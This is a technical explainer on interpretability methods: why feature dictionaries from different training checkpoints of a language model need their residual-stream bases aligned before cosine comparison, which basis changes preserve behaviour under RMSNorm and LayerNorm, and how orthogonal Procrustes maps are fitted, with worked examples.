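# Aligning residual-stream bases between training checkpoints before comparing feature dictionaries

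## Why can features from two checkpoints not be compared directly?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a language model turns input text into output text. One common approach breaks the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that respond to something a person can name, such as plural nouns, legal citations or percent signs. Most of this work studies finished models, but some follows features through training by using checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights that developers save as it trains. Researchers can use a series of checkpoints to study when a feature appeared, whether it lasted, and how fine-tuning (a later round of training on narrower material) affected it.

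*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) tracked the accuracy of Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a test of English grammar. Accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance, after 128 million tokens of training text to above 90% after 4 billion (a token is a word or a piece of one). These scores show when the model improved, but not what it learned. Finding that out requires comparing the features from before and after the change and deciding which of them are the same.

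The usual way to decide whether two features match is to compare their directions in the model's internal space. But each direction is a list of coordinates, and the coordinate system can differ between two checkpoints even where the model does exactly the same thing. The same feature can therefore have different coordinates in each checkpoint.

Most of the evidence comes from small and fairly old models, because few developers publish their checkpoints. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists 154 checkpoints for each Pythia model (70 million to 12 billion parameters) and none for Llama 3, Gemma 2 or Qwen 3.

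### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that carry one vector for each token of the text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers from a lookup table. Each layer takes input from the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. The weights that take input from the stream are called reader weights, and the weights that add to it are called writer weights. The last reader turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

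Layers read from and write to the residual stream linearly. A layer reads by forming weighted sums of the coordinates, and no coordinate gets special treatment. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could therefore rotate the residual stream, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. This makes the coordinate system, or basis, largely a free choice, although the exact conditions depend on details such as how the model normalizes its activations. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* also reports that the coordinates of trained models are not quite as arbitrary in practice as the theory implies.

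Two checkpoints from one training run start from the same random weights, so their bases may stay close, but how close has to be measured.

### Features as directions

A residual-stream vector is hard to interpret as it stands. Single coordinates rarely correspond to single features, and models appear to hold more features than they have coordinates, by giving them directions that overlap a little. The standard tool for pulling these apart is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on a model's activations. It has two halves. For an activation x, the encoder computes one number for each feature i, the feature's activation:

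fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

The dot product with the encoder direction eᵢ measures how far x extends along that direction once the SAE has subtracted a fixed vector b, the decoder bias. The encoder bias cᵢ moves the threshold at which the feature switches on, and the max turns negative results into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from whatever is switched on:

x̂ = b + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + … + fₘ(x) dₘ

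Each dᵢ is a decoder direction, the vector that feature i adds to the reconstruction when it is active, and the full set of m directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts all of these quantities to bring x̂ close to x, while a penalty on the sum of the feature activations keeps most of them at zero for any one token. Researchers usually fix every dᵢ at length 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by pairing tiny activations with long vectors. (Variants exist. Some SAEs skip the subtraction of b, and TopK SAEs keep only the k largest activations in place of the penalty.)

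Researchers compare two decoder directions by their cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

A cosine means little unless it is compared with the value expected by chance, which depends heavily on the number of dimensions. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the cosine between two random directions in d dimensions as on the order of 1/√d, and *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) proves that nearly all such pairs approach a right angle as d grows. The typical size of the cosine is 0.71 in two dimensions and about 0.04 in the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70m. A cosine of 0.5 is therefore overwhelming evidence of some relation in Pythia-70m, though it would be unremarkable in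 two dimensions.

Searching for the best match somewhat raises the cosine expected by chance. The highest cosine between one direction and 4,096 random ones in 512 dimensions is around 0.16, which is still far below the values that researchers count as a match.

### Pairing two dictionaries

The features in an SAE have no inherent order, so comparing feature 12 at one checkpoint with its counterpart at another first requires finding that counterpart. Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that shuffling an SAE's features, in the same order in the encoder and decoder, changes neither the features nor the function it computes, though the weights look quite different.

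Paulo and Belrose match features one to one. They compute the cosine similarity between every feature in the first dictionary and every feature in the second, then use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard and efficient method for assignment problems, to find the pairing with the highest average similarity. A simpler method pairs each feature with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, but it can assign many features to the same counterpart. Paulo and Belrose found that the two methods agree for the vast majority of features. They count a feature as shared if matching the encoder directions and matching the decoder directions separately give the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses Hungarian matching on both sets of directions.

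*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, a single dictionary for several checkpoints. The encoder computes one activation for each feature from all the checkpoints together, and each feature has a separate decoder direction for each checkpoint. This removes the need to match features between checkpoints, but each decoder direction is still in its own checkpoint's coordinate system.

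### A rotation of 30 degrees

A two-dimensional example shows the effect of a change of basis. Suppose that at checkpoint A the residual stream for some token is the vector (2, 1). A reader with weights (1, 0) then outputs 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2. Suppose also that an SAE has two features with decoder directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1), that each feature's encoder direction equals its decoder direction, and that all biases are zero. The features then have activations 2 and 1, and the SAE reconstructs the vector exactly.

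At checkpoint B, the writer weights have rotated by 30 degrees, so every activation has too. Every reader weight has also rotated by 30 degrees. The features of a second SAE trained perfectly on the new activations are rotated by the same angle.

| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Residual-stream vector | (2, 1) | (1.23, 1.87) |
| Reader weights | (1, 0) | (0.87, 0.50) |
| Reader output | 2 | 2 |
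| First decoder direction | (1, 0) | (0.87, 0.50) |
| Second decoder direction | (0, 1) | (−0.50, 0.87) |
| Feature activations | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |

The reader's output is the same, and so is everything that later layers compute from it, including the model's text. But the cosine between the old and new d₁ is 1 × 0.87 + 0 × 0.50 = 0.87, the cosine of 30 degrees, and the cosine for d₂ is the same. A researcher who relied on these raw cosines would report that every feature in the model had drifted, even though none had changed its role. Rotating the second dictionary back by 30 degrees returns both cosines to 1.

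Applying the first SAE to the new activations, instead of using a second SAE, causes a similar problem. Its encoder computes activations of 1.23 and 1.87, so the second feature looks stronger than the first, although the first is twice as strong. The reconstruction is still accurate in this example because two perpendicular directions span the whole plane. With a sparse dictionary in a large space, the reconstruction fails too. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) transferred an SAE between two checkpoints of Pythia-70m, at training steps 3,000 and 143,000. The explained variance, which is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures, was −0.86, worse than always guessing the average activation. After a rotation that McCann fitted to the activations, it was +0.73.

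A 30-degree rotation is also a mild case. At 60 degrees, both old features in the example have the new d₁ as their nearest neighbour, so nearest-neighbour matching gets one of them wrong, though the Hungarian algorithm still finds the right pairs. A random rotation in 512 dimensions would reduce the cosine between a feature and its true counterpart to the chance level of about 0.04. No method that relies on raw cosines could then match the features, even though the two models would be functionally identical.

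*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) defines the cosine between decoder directions for two SAEs at the same location in one fixed model, where both sets of directions lie in one space. Two checkpoints have separate spaces with the same number of dimensions, so taking a cosine across them assumes that their coordinates correspond. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), which compares a language model's dictionary before and after the model learns to handle images, states openly that its method assumes changes to particular features and not "an arbitrary wholesale rotation of the representation". It reports that dictionaries from text inputs stayed closely aligned with the original ones. This supports the assumption for the models it studied, but does not justify it for an early checkpoint and a late one.

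The cosine similarity between two features' decoder vectors also doesn't show whether the features respond to the same inputs. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that, even with perfect reconstruction, two features with a decoder cosine of 1 can never be active together, while two with a decoder cosine of 0 can have exactly proportional activations on every input.

### Four reasons for a low cosine

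A cosine below 1 between two matched decoder directions can have four causes: a change of basis that doesn't affect what the model computes, a real change in the model, a different solution found in dictionary training, and an error in the fitted map. All four can be present at once.

In the 30-degree example, only the basis changes. The weights change with the coordinates, so the model's outputs stay the same. Alignment is supposed to remove this part of the difference between checkpoints.

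Most researchers are looking for real changes in the model. Bayazit and colleagues trained a crosscoder on Pythia-1B checkpoints taken after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens and estimated how much each feature mattered for the grammar test at each point. One feature, which detects the word fragment "-ans", had 53% of its total effect at the first checkpoint and 15% at the last. A feature that detects prepositions had nearly all of its effect at the last. A reorganization this large may well move features relative to one another, in which case a lower cosine is evidence of a real change.

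Dictionaries can also differ when the model is the same, because SAE training can reach many different solutions and the random starting weights help determine which one. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with about 32,000 features each on the same layer of the same model (the output of an MLP layer in Pythia-160M, not the residual stream), using the same data in the same order. By their definition, the SAEs shared only 42% of their features. Since the model was the same, the mismatch came entirely from the SAEs. Any claim about drift needs to account for this source of variation, including Xu and colleagues' claim that decoder directions keep moving after a feature's meaning has settled.

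Correcting for a change of basis can introduce an error of its own, because researchers do not know the true rotation and have to estimate it from data. If the basis had turned by 30 degrees and the estimate were 20, the corrected cosines would be 0.98 instead of 1. If the basis had not moved at all and the fit rotated it by 10 degrees, the correction itself would cause the same shortfall and create apparent drift.

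A single cosine of 0.87 is compatible with any of the four. The pattern across many features is more informative, because a rotation moves them all together and preserves the angles between features in each dictionary. In the example, d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular at both checkpoints. If the model had changed only one of them, the angle between them would usually have changed too. But that angle can also change when SAE training converges to a different solution, so a changed angle rules out a pure rotation but doesn't show that the model itself has changed.

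## Which changes to the residual stream leave the model's behaviour unchanged?

The reader in the 30-degree example took a plain dot product with the residual stream. A real transformer normalizes the stream before each reader, and the type of normalization determines which changes of basis leave the model's behaviour unchanged. These are usually the rotations and reflections, combined with one overall change of scale. Learned gains, tied embeddings and an older normalization called LayerNorm create exceptions.

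Much of the mathematics comes from work on compressing models. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits, works badly when a few coordinates are far larger than the rest. A rotation spreads these outliers over all the coordinates, but it is only useful if the model's output stays the same, so engineers had to work out when a rotation preserves the output.

### Rotating a pre-norm transformer

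Each layer of a transformer has two blocks, an attention block and an MLP. In a pre-norm transformer, each block normalizes a copy of the residual-stream vector x, reads from that copy and adds its output to the original x. Llama and Qwen models normalize with RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root-mean-square size:

N(x) = x / rms(x), where rms(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Leaving aside biases and the learned gains that follow the division, one block computes

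x_new = x + U h(W N(x))

Here W is the reader matrix, U is the writer matrix, and h stands for everything between them, such as the attention pattern or the MLP's nonlinearity.

Now multiply every residual-stream vector by an orthogonal matrix Q. An orthogonal map keeps lengths, so rms(Qx) = rms(x) and therefore N(Qx) = Q N(x). Rotating and then normalizing gives the same vector as normalizing and then rotating. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, used this property to prove that an entire RMSNorm transformer computes the same function after the following changes:

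- Each embedding e becomes Qe.
- Each reader matrix W becomes WQᵀ, including the last one, which produces the token scores.
- Each writer matrix U becomes QU, and any bias b that it adds to the stream becomes Qb.
- Biases that a block adds after reading stay as they are.

The proof follows the vector through one block. The stream holds Qx, so the norm outputs Q N(x). The new reader computes WQᵀQ N(x), which equals W N(x) because QᵀQ is the identity matrix, so h receives the same input as before. The new writer adds QU h(W N(x)), and the sum is Q x_new. The next block therefore also starts from a rotated vector, and the same argument applies to each later block. The last reader cancels Q, so the model's output is unchanged.

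In the 30-degree example, both (2, 1) and its rotated version (1.23, 1.87) have a root-mean-square size of 1.58. The reader outputs 2/1.58 = 1.26 in both cases.

Q cancels in each component that reads the residual stream, so attention patterns and MLP neuron activations don't change. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) also lists several symmetries within blocks, such as reordering an MLP's hidden neurons. These leave the residual stream unchanged, so they cannot affect a dictionary trained on it.

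### One map for the whole model

The last step of the proof works only if x and the block's output are rotated by the same Q. If a block's output were rotated by a different matrix R, the sum would be Qx + RU h(W N(x)), and no single rotation would turn that back into x_new. Every block adds to the same stream, so the embeddings, all the layers and the unembedding must use the same rotation.

Ashkboos and colleagues ran into this limit when they built SliceGPT. They wanted to delete the least important directions at each block, but those directions differed between blocks, so each block needed its own rotation. They therefore had to add a matrix to the skip connection (the path that carries x past the block) to convert one block's basis to the next, and they could not merge this matrix into the existing weights. Van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, derives the same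 restriction for LayerNorm models and removes it with the same kind of matrix. Standard transformers do not have this matrix, so all their blocks must share one rotation.

In *ARO*, a paper on a new training algorithm, Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the maps differ between weight matrices. They measured the largest change in the predicted next-token distribution of a randomly initialized transformer with about a million parameters. One shared rotation caused essentially no change. A separate random rotation for each weight matrix caused a significant change, and a separate random invertible matrix for each caused a much larger one.

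A rotation between checkpoints that leaves the model's behaviour unchanged must be the same at layer 3 as at layer 9. If the rotations fitted at the two layers differ by more than the fitting error, the change between checkpoints is not just such a rotation.

### Learned gains

After dividing by rms(x), RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Each norm has its own vector of gains γ, and its full output is diag(γ) N(x), where diag(γ) is the diagonal matrix of those gains. The simple argument fails here because the gains act on particular coordinates.

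Suppose the gains in the two-dimensional example are (2, 1). Before the rotation, the normalized vector is (1.26, 0.63), the gains scale it to (2.53, 0.63), and the reader (1, 0) outputs 2.53. After the 30-degree rotation, with the same gains, the rotated reader outputs 1.94.

The solution is to absorb the gains into the reader before rotating. Doubling a coordinate and then giving it a weight of 1 is the same as giving it a weight of 2, so the reader (1, 0) with gains (2, 1) can become the reader (2, 0) with gains (1, 1). The norm then treats all coordinates alike, so rotation leaves the output unchanged. The rotated reader is (1.73, 1.00), and its output is again 2.53. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) replaces each reader matrix W with W diag(γ) Qᵀ in this way, and *ConQuR* (2026) describes the same two steps as the mechanism behind earlier rotation-based quantization.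 Absorbing the gains changes only what happens after the stream, so the residual-stream vectors and any SAE trained on them stay the same.

Real checkpoints keep their gains, of course, but this doesn't rule out a rotation between them. Suppose the second checkpoint has some other gains γ′, none of them zero. Its readers compute exactly the same thing as the first checkpoint's if

W′ = W diag(γ) Qᵀ diag(γ′)⁻¹

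In the example, with the gains left at (2, 1), this reader is (0.87, 1.00) and its output is 2.53. The compensating reader is an ordinary set of weights that training could in principle reach, although it is no longer just a rotation of the old reader. Experiments are needed to show whether training does reach such weights.

### When coordinates have to keep their identity

Some results concern single coordinates rather than directions, such as a finding that coordinate 17 matters for some behaviour, or a list with one number for each coordinate. These results lose their meaning after a general rotation, which mixes every coordinate with every other. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) identifies which orthogonal maps remain if the gains stay explicit and the norm's output has to undergo the same map as its input.

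With explicit gains, this condition means that Q diag(γ) Qᵀ must be diagonal at every norm in the model, because a gain vector stores only one number per coordinate. A general rotation would need a full matrix instead. *Astro* (2026) raises the same obstacle for quantization, where such a rotation would turn a coordinate-by-coordinate operation that takes little compute into a dense layer with d² parameters.

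The matrix Q diag(γ) Qᵀ scales vectors along the rotated first axis by γ₁, along the rotated second axis by γ₂, and so on. A diagonal matrix whose entries all differ scales vectors this way only along the coordinate axes, so Q must map every axis onto an axis, in either direction. Such a map is called a signed permutation, which reorders the coordinates and can flip any of their signs. The gains are reordered too but keep their signs, because the flips are applied to the vector itself. For example, a quarter turn takes the vector (2, 1) to (−1, 2), the gains (2, 1) to (1, 2) and the reader (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the output is still 2.53.

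Sweeney's theorem requires that no two coordinates have the same gains at every norm. If two did, a rotation that mixed only those two would also leave the model's behaviour unchanged. In five public checkpoints, ties at a single norm involved up to 345 coordinates, but no pair was tied at every norm. Sweeney also applied random signed permutations to RMSNorm models including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The token scores changed by at most about 0.0001, which is rounding error. In a test on TinyLlama with added biases that write to the stream, leaving those biases out of the permutation changed the scores by up to 10.1.

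This theorem is consistent with SliceGPT and QuaRot because it adds a requirement. Every rotation is allowed if only the model's function has to be preserved, but only signed permutations are allowed if each coordinate also has to remain a single coordinate, with explicit gains. Sweeney makes the same distinction. The rotation result is the relevant one for comparing dictionaries, because a feature in a dictionary is a direction and doesn't need to line up with any axis. A researcher who searched only for signed permutations could miss a rotation that leaves the model's function unchanged.

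### Tied embeddings

The stricter condition applies again in the many models with tied embeddings, which use a single matrix both to look up each token's embedding and to compute the final token scores. *A Method for Layer Bit-Width Allocation in LLM Quantization via Performance Maximization* (2026) describes this arrangement in Gemma-3.

Rotation alone keeps the embedding and unembedding matrices tied, because both have to rotate by the same Q. Absorbing the final norm's gains breaks the tie, because it rescales the unembedding but not the embedding. The model then needs two separate matrices, which is no problem for compression because engineers can store both. Once the gains are absorbed, any rotation is allowed.

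Two checkpoints of a tied model, however, are both tied. Let E be the shared matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and let γ be the final gains. The scores are E diag(γ) N(x). Rotating the embeddings turns E into EQᵀ, and with new final gains γ′ the scores become EQᵀ diag(γ′) Q N(x). The two sets of scores agree for every x only if diag(γ′) = Q diag(γ) Qᵀ (assuming the rows of E span the whole space, as they normally would with a vocabulary much larger than d). This is the same condition as in the signed-permutation theorem, but here it comes from the final norm alone and constrains the model's function. If the final gains all differ, two tied checkpoints with identical behaviour cannot be related by a general rotation. If the gains are nearly equal, a rotation changes the scores only slightly, so the strength of the restriction depends on how unequal they are.

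### LayerNorm and the all-ones direction

The Pythia models, which supply most of the evidence on features during training, use LayerNorm. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) gives the standard definition: subtract the mean of the vector's coordinates from each of them, divide by their standard deviation, multiply by gains γ and add learned offsets β. In the notation used here,

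LN(x) = diag(γ) N(Mx) + β

where M is the matrix that subtracts the mean. The offsets are harmless, since the next reader's bias can absorb them. The mean subtraction is the real difference from RMSNorm. It removes the part of x that points along the all-ones direction (1, 1, …, 1), so nothing that a block writes in that direction ever reaches a reader.

A rotation commutes with LayerNorm only if it preserves or reverses the all-ones direction. Otherwise LayerNorm would subtract a component of the rotated vector that downstream layers use and leave in one that it should have removed. Van Nierop identifies the permitted rotations as those of the remaining d − 1 dimensions. In Pythia-70m's 512-dimensional stream, this restriction leaves 130,305 of the 130,816 rotational degrees of freedom.

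Compression researchers make the remaining rotations possible by rewriting the model. Ashkboos and colleagues subtract the mean from everything that writes to the stream, so that LayerNorm has no mean to remove, then replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm. *RoSTE* (2025) describes this procedure for Pythia. The resulting RMSNorm network allows any rotation. Ordinary Pythia checkpoints use LayerNorm, however, so a rotation between two of them must preserve the all-ones direction to leave behaviour unchanged.

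Flipping the signs of coordinates independently changes LayerNorm's output, because it changes the mean that LayerNorm subtracts. Sweeney finds that, for LayerNorm with explicit gains, the only changes that preserve the model's behaviour are reorderings of the coordinates, optionally combined with flipping all the signs at once. Applying independent sign flips to GPT-2 changed its token scores by as much as 105.8. Gong and colleagues found that replacing RMSNorm with LayerNorm in their rotated model changed its predictions very little, but their model was untrained. With random weights, the mean of the coordinates is typically close to zero, so LayerNorm subtracts little. The GPT-2 result is therefore the better guide to trained checkpoints.

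LayerNorm also permits something that RMSNorm does not. Blocks can add any amount along the all-ones direction, a different amount for each token if need be, without affecting any reader. (Tied embeddings limit this slightly. A shift in the embeddings also enters the token scores, and it leaves the probabilities unchanged only if it is the same for every token in the vocabulary.)

Changes along the all-ones direction can lower the cosine similarity between decoder directions even though they don't affect what any layer computes. For example, if a decoder direction of length 1 is at right angles to the all-ones direction and gains a component of length 0.5 along it by the next checkpoint, the cosine similarity between the two versions is 0.89. Subtracting the mean of each decoder direction's entries from those entries before the comparison removes this effect.

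### Rescaling, shifting and stretching

Suppose that every write to the stream, including the embeddings, grows by the same positive factor c. The norm divides by the vector's size, so it cancels c almost completely. What is left comes from ε:

N(cx) = x / √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d + ε/c²)

Multiplying the residual stream by c has the same effect on the norm's output as dividing ε by c². For a vector of root-mean-square size 1 and an ε of 0.00001, shrinking the stream tenfold lowers the output by about 0.05%. Enlarging the stream reduces the effect of ε. If the input and output embeddings are tied, scaling their shared matrix by c also multiplies the token scores by c, so the final norm's gains and any offsets must be divided by c to compensate.

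*Layer Normalization* (2016), which introduced the method, notes that the invariance holds for each input separately, so in principle the scaling factor could differ between tokens. *FPTQuant* (2025) uses this for quantization, since the size of the residual stream can vary enormously from token to token, but it has to compute the factor while the model runs. Fixed weights treat all tokens alike, so the general case between two ordinary checkpoints is a single factor shared by all tokens. This factor doesn't affect cosines between decoder directions, but it matters when an SAE from one checkpoint runs on activations from another, because the SAE's thresholds are not rescaled.

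Adding a constant vector v to the stream generally changes the behaviour of a model that uses RMSNorm. The norm outputs (x + v)/rms(x + v), so a layer that reads this through weights W gains the extra term Wv/rms(x + v). A bias could cancel this term if it were constant, but its size varies with x, and the shift also changes the divisor for the rest of the vector. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) presents this as a deliberate trade, in which RMSNorm keeps LayerNorm's invariance to rescaling but gives up its invariance to re-centring. LayerNorm itself is invariant only to shifts along the all-ones direction.

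A stretch or shear fails for a related reason. Let A be any invertible matrix, and let the readers undo it by using WA⁻¹ in place of W. Ignoring ε, the reader's output is

WA⁻¹ N(Ax) = W N(x) · rms(x)/rms(Ax)

The vector keeps its direction, and the only error is a single scale factor for each token. Doubling the first coordinate in the example turns (2, 1) into (4, 1) and shrinks the readers' outputs to 54% of their original size. For a token at (1, 2), the same stretch shrinks them to 79%, so no fixed change to the weights can correct both. The factor is the same for every x only if A is a rotation or reflection combined with a uniform rescaling.

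However, a model never visits every possible x, so a map can leave its behaviour almost unchanged in practice without being exactly equivalent. *LATMiX* (Gordon, Dikstein and colleagues, 2026) gives up exact equivalence to improve quantization. It starts from a rotation and trains a general affine map, with a loss that keeps the transformed, quantized model's predictions close to the original's. The maps quickly moved away from orthogonality during training. Yet when they were merged into Qwen3-8B without quantizing it, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) stayed between 10.236 and 10.248, against 10.246 for the original. An average like this can hide changes on individual tokens. More importantly, the training selected for maps that preserve the model's predictions. An affine map fitted to make two checkpoints' activations match has no such constraint, so a good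 fit is not evidence that the difference it removes had no effect on behaviour.

### Conditions for each kind of change

All of these conditions assume that one map applies at every layer and that the weights change to match.

| Change to the stream | Functionless with RMSNorm? | Functionless with LayerNorm? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rotation or reflection | Yes, if the readers compensate for the gains. With tied embeddings, only if Q diag(γ) Qᵀ is diagonal for the final gains. | Under the same conditions, and only if the map keeps or reverses the all-ones direction. |
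| Signed permutation | Yes. The gains can stay explicit and the embeddings tied. | Only if all the signs are the same. |
| Uniform rescaling | Yes, apart from the effect of ε. With tied embeddings, the final gains must compensate. | Yes, with the same qualifications; the final offsets must compensate too. |
| Constant shift | No. | Only along the all-ones direction. |
| General affine map | Only if it amounts to a permitted rotation or reflection with a uniform rescaling. | Only if it amounts to the same, plus any change along the all-ones direction. |

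## How are alignment maps fitted and applied to a dictionary?

Researchers have to estimate the map between two checkpoints' bases from activations, because training doesn't record how the basis changes. They run the same text through both checkpoints, find the rotation or affine map that brings one set of activations closest to the other, and then apply that map to a dictionary.

### Collecting paired activations

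The researcher runs a reference checkpoint, A, and another checkpoint, B, on the same token sequences and records the residual-stream vector at one site, such as the output of layer 3. Each token gives a pair of vectors, which become matching rows of two matrices, X_a for A and X_b for B. Both matrices are n × d, where n is the number of tokens and d is the width of the stream. The researcher subtracts each matrix's average row from all of its rows, fits the map on some of the text and measures the error on the rest.

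McCann fitted the rotation between the two Pythia-70m checkpoints on a single batch of activations. Sweeney fitted maps between Qwen models on one part of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and tested them on another. In one comparison, each part supplied 70,656 activations from three layers. Pooling the layers gives one map for all of them, as a function-preserving rotation requires. But activations usually grow with depth, so the deepest layer will dominate the fit unless each layer is scaled separately first.

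*Physically Organized Latent Spaces in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (2026), a paper on aerodynamics, measures the error of a fitted map R as ‖X_b R − X_a‖ / ‖X_a‖, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The map's explained variance is one minus the square of this ratio.

Success on an artificial change of basis is a poor guide to how many tokens are needed to align two real checkpoints. When Sweeney applied a known signed permutation to TinyLlama, 22 tokens were enough to recover it exactly. Between Qwen2.5-1.5B and a version trained further on mathematics, a fit on 39 tokens agreed with a fit on 36,010 tokens for only 5.7% of coordinates, while a fit on 27,044 tokens agreed for 93.6%. These fits looked for signed permutations rather than general rotations.

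### Pairs from tokens, not from features

This kind of alignment predates SAEs. In *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016) trained separate word vectors on the books of each decade. Training left each decade's vectors in an arbitrary orientation, so the researchers paired each word with itself in the next decade, fitted an orthogonal map and measured how far each word had moved. With one of their three embedding methods, seven of the ten words that moved farthest in English fiction between the 1900s and the 1990s had really changed in meaning, including "gay" and "headed".

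That study paired vectors by spelling, without using the vectors themselves to choose the matches. Activations from different checkpoints can be paired by token in the same way. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) pairs activations at the last token of 26,074 exam questions to rotate nine smaller Pythia models into the space of the 12-billion-parameter one. It describes this step only for the comparison across model sizes. To compare checkpoints, it applies the final checkpoint's SAE to earlier activations and finds fewer than 3% of concepts active in the first 1,000 steps. Some of that shortfall could come from a difference in basis rather than from missing concepts.

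A researcher with two dictionaries might prefer to fit the rotation on decoder directions, because there are thousands of them. The researcher must first pair the directions, usually by raw cosine, which selects pairs that are already close without alignment. The fit then raises the cosines of those same pairs, so it is circular to report the higher cosines as evidence that the features match.

A rotation can closely align features even if they were wrongly paired. For 512 pairs of unrelated random directions in 512 dimensions, the best rotation raises the average cosine to about 0.75, above the 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose require for a shared feature. Testing on held-out pairs doesn't fully solve the problem if those pairs were also chosen by raw cosine. Matching features by the tokens on which they activate would avoid this circularity, since activations don't depend on the basis.

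### Deriving the best rotation

Each activation is a row, so a map R multiplies it from the right. Orthogonal Procrustes looks for the orthogonal R that minimizes ‖X_b R − X_a‖², the total squared distance between the rotated activations from B and their partners from A. An orthogonal map keeps lengths, so ‖X_b R‖ = ‖X_b‖ and the total expands to

‖X_b R − X_a‖² = ‖X_b‖² + ‖X_a‖² − 2 tr(Rᵀ X_bᵀ X_a)

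Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on R. The trace in that term is the sum of the dot products between partners after rotation, so minimizing the distance means maximizing that sum.

The singular value decomposition writes the d × d matrix X_bᵀX_a as U S Vᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal with non-negative entries s₁, s₂, …, s_d. Substituting it gives

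tr(Rᵀ U S Vᵀ) = s₁Z₁₁ + s₂Z₂₂ + … + s_d Z_dd, where Z = VᵀRᵀU

Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too, and none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when every diagonal entry equals 1, which makes Z the identity matrix. Solving VᵀRᵀU = I gives

R = U Vᵀ

Peter Schönemann published this solution in 1966. It takes little compute, because X_bᵀX_a can be accumulated batch by batch and the decomposition then involves only a d × d matrix. R may include a reflection. Reflections preserve an RMSNorm model's function just as rotations do, so there is usually no reason to exclude them.

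If B's activations are also larger or smaller overall, the fit can include a positive scale factor α and minimize ‖αX_b R − X_a‖². The best R stays the same, because α only multiplies the trace. Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives

α = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_d) / ‖X_b‖²

Suppose three tokens have the following centred activations, and that B's are A's after a rotation by 30 degrees and a doubling in size.

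| Token | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (2.46, 3.73) |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | (−2.73, 0.73) |
| 3 | (−1, −2) | (0.27, −4.46) |

The matrix X_bᵀX_a has rows (7.39, −0.80) and (11.20, 13.39). Its singular values are 18 and 6, and R = UVᵀ has rows (0.87, −0.50) and (0.50, 0.87). The singular values add up to 24 and the squared entries of X_b add up to 48, so the scale α is 24/48 = 0.5. Applying R to the first token of B gives (4, 2), and multiplying by α gives (2, 1), which matches the first token of A exactly. The other two tokens also match exactly.

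### Normalizing the activations

Researchers often normalize the activations before fitting, and the choice of normalization affects what the fitted map means. Uniform rescaling multiplies every coordinate of every token by the same number, but several common normalizations do more than that.

| Normalization | What it removes | Effect on an exact rotation between checkpoints |
| --- | --- | --- |
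| Subtracting each checkpoint's mean | A constant shift | None |
| Dividing by one scale per checkpoint | A difference in overall size | None |
| Dividing each token's vector by its length | All differences in length between tokens | None |
| Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation | Differences in spread between coordinates | Usually distorts it |
| Whitening | All differences in spread, and all correlations | None, but other linear changes now look like rotations too |

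Centring the activations before fitting the map keeps a large mean from dominating the fit. If the mean is ten times as long as a typical deviation from it, it accounts for about 99% of the activations' average squared length, and an uncentred fit will mostly align the two means. Each checkpoint needs its own mean, as in *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* by Truong and Phan (2026). Centring removes the difference between the means, but that difference is worth reporting separately. It may be a real change, because adding a constant vector to the residual stream generally changes an RMSNorm model's behaviour.

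Pythia uses LayerNorm, so fitting the map also requires subtracting the all-ones component from each vector. If the activations vary in every other direction, the fitted rotation then automatically satisfies LayerNorm's condition on the all-ones direction.

**One scale per checkpoint** does the same job as α.

**Unit-length normalization** divides each token's activation by its own length. This preserves an exact rotation between checkpoints, since rotation doesn't change lengths. But the fit can't detect a change that makes some activations longer and others shorter without changing their direction. An SAE trained on raw activations has thresholds that depend on length, so the test should still use raw activations.

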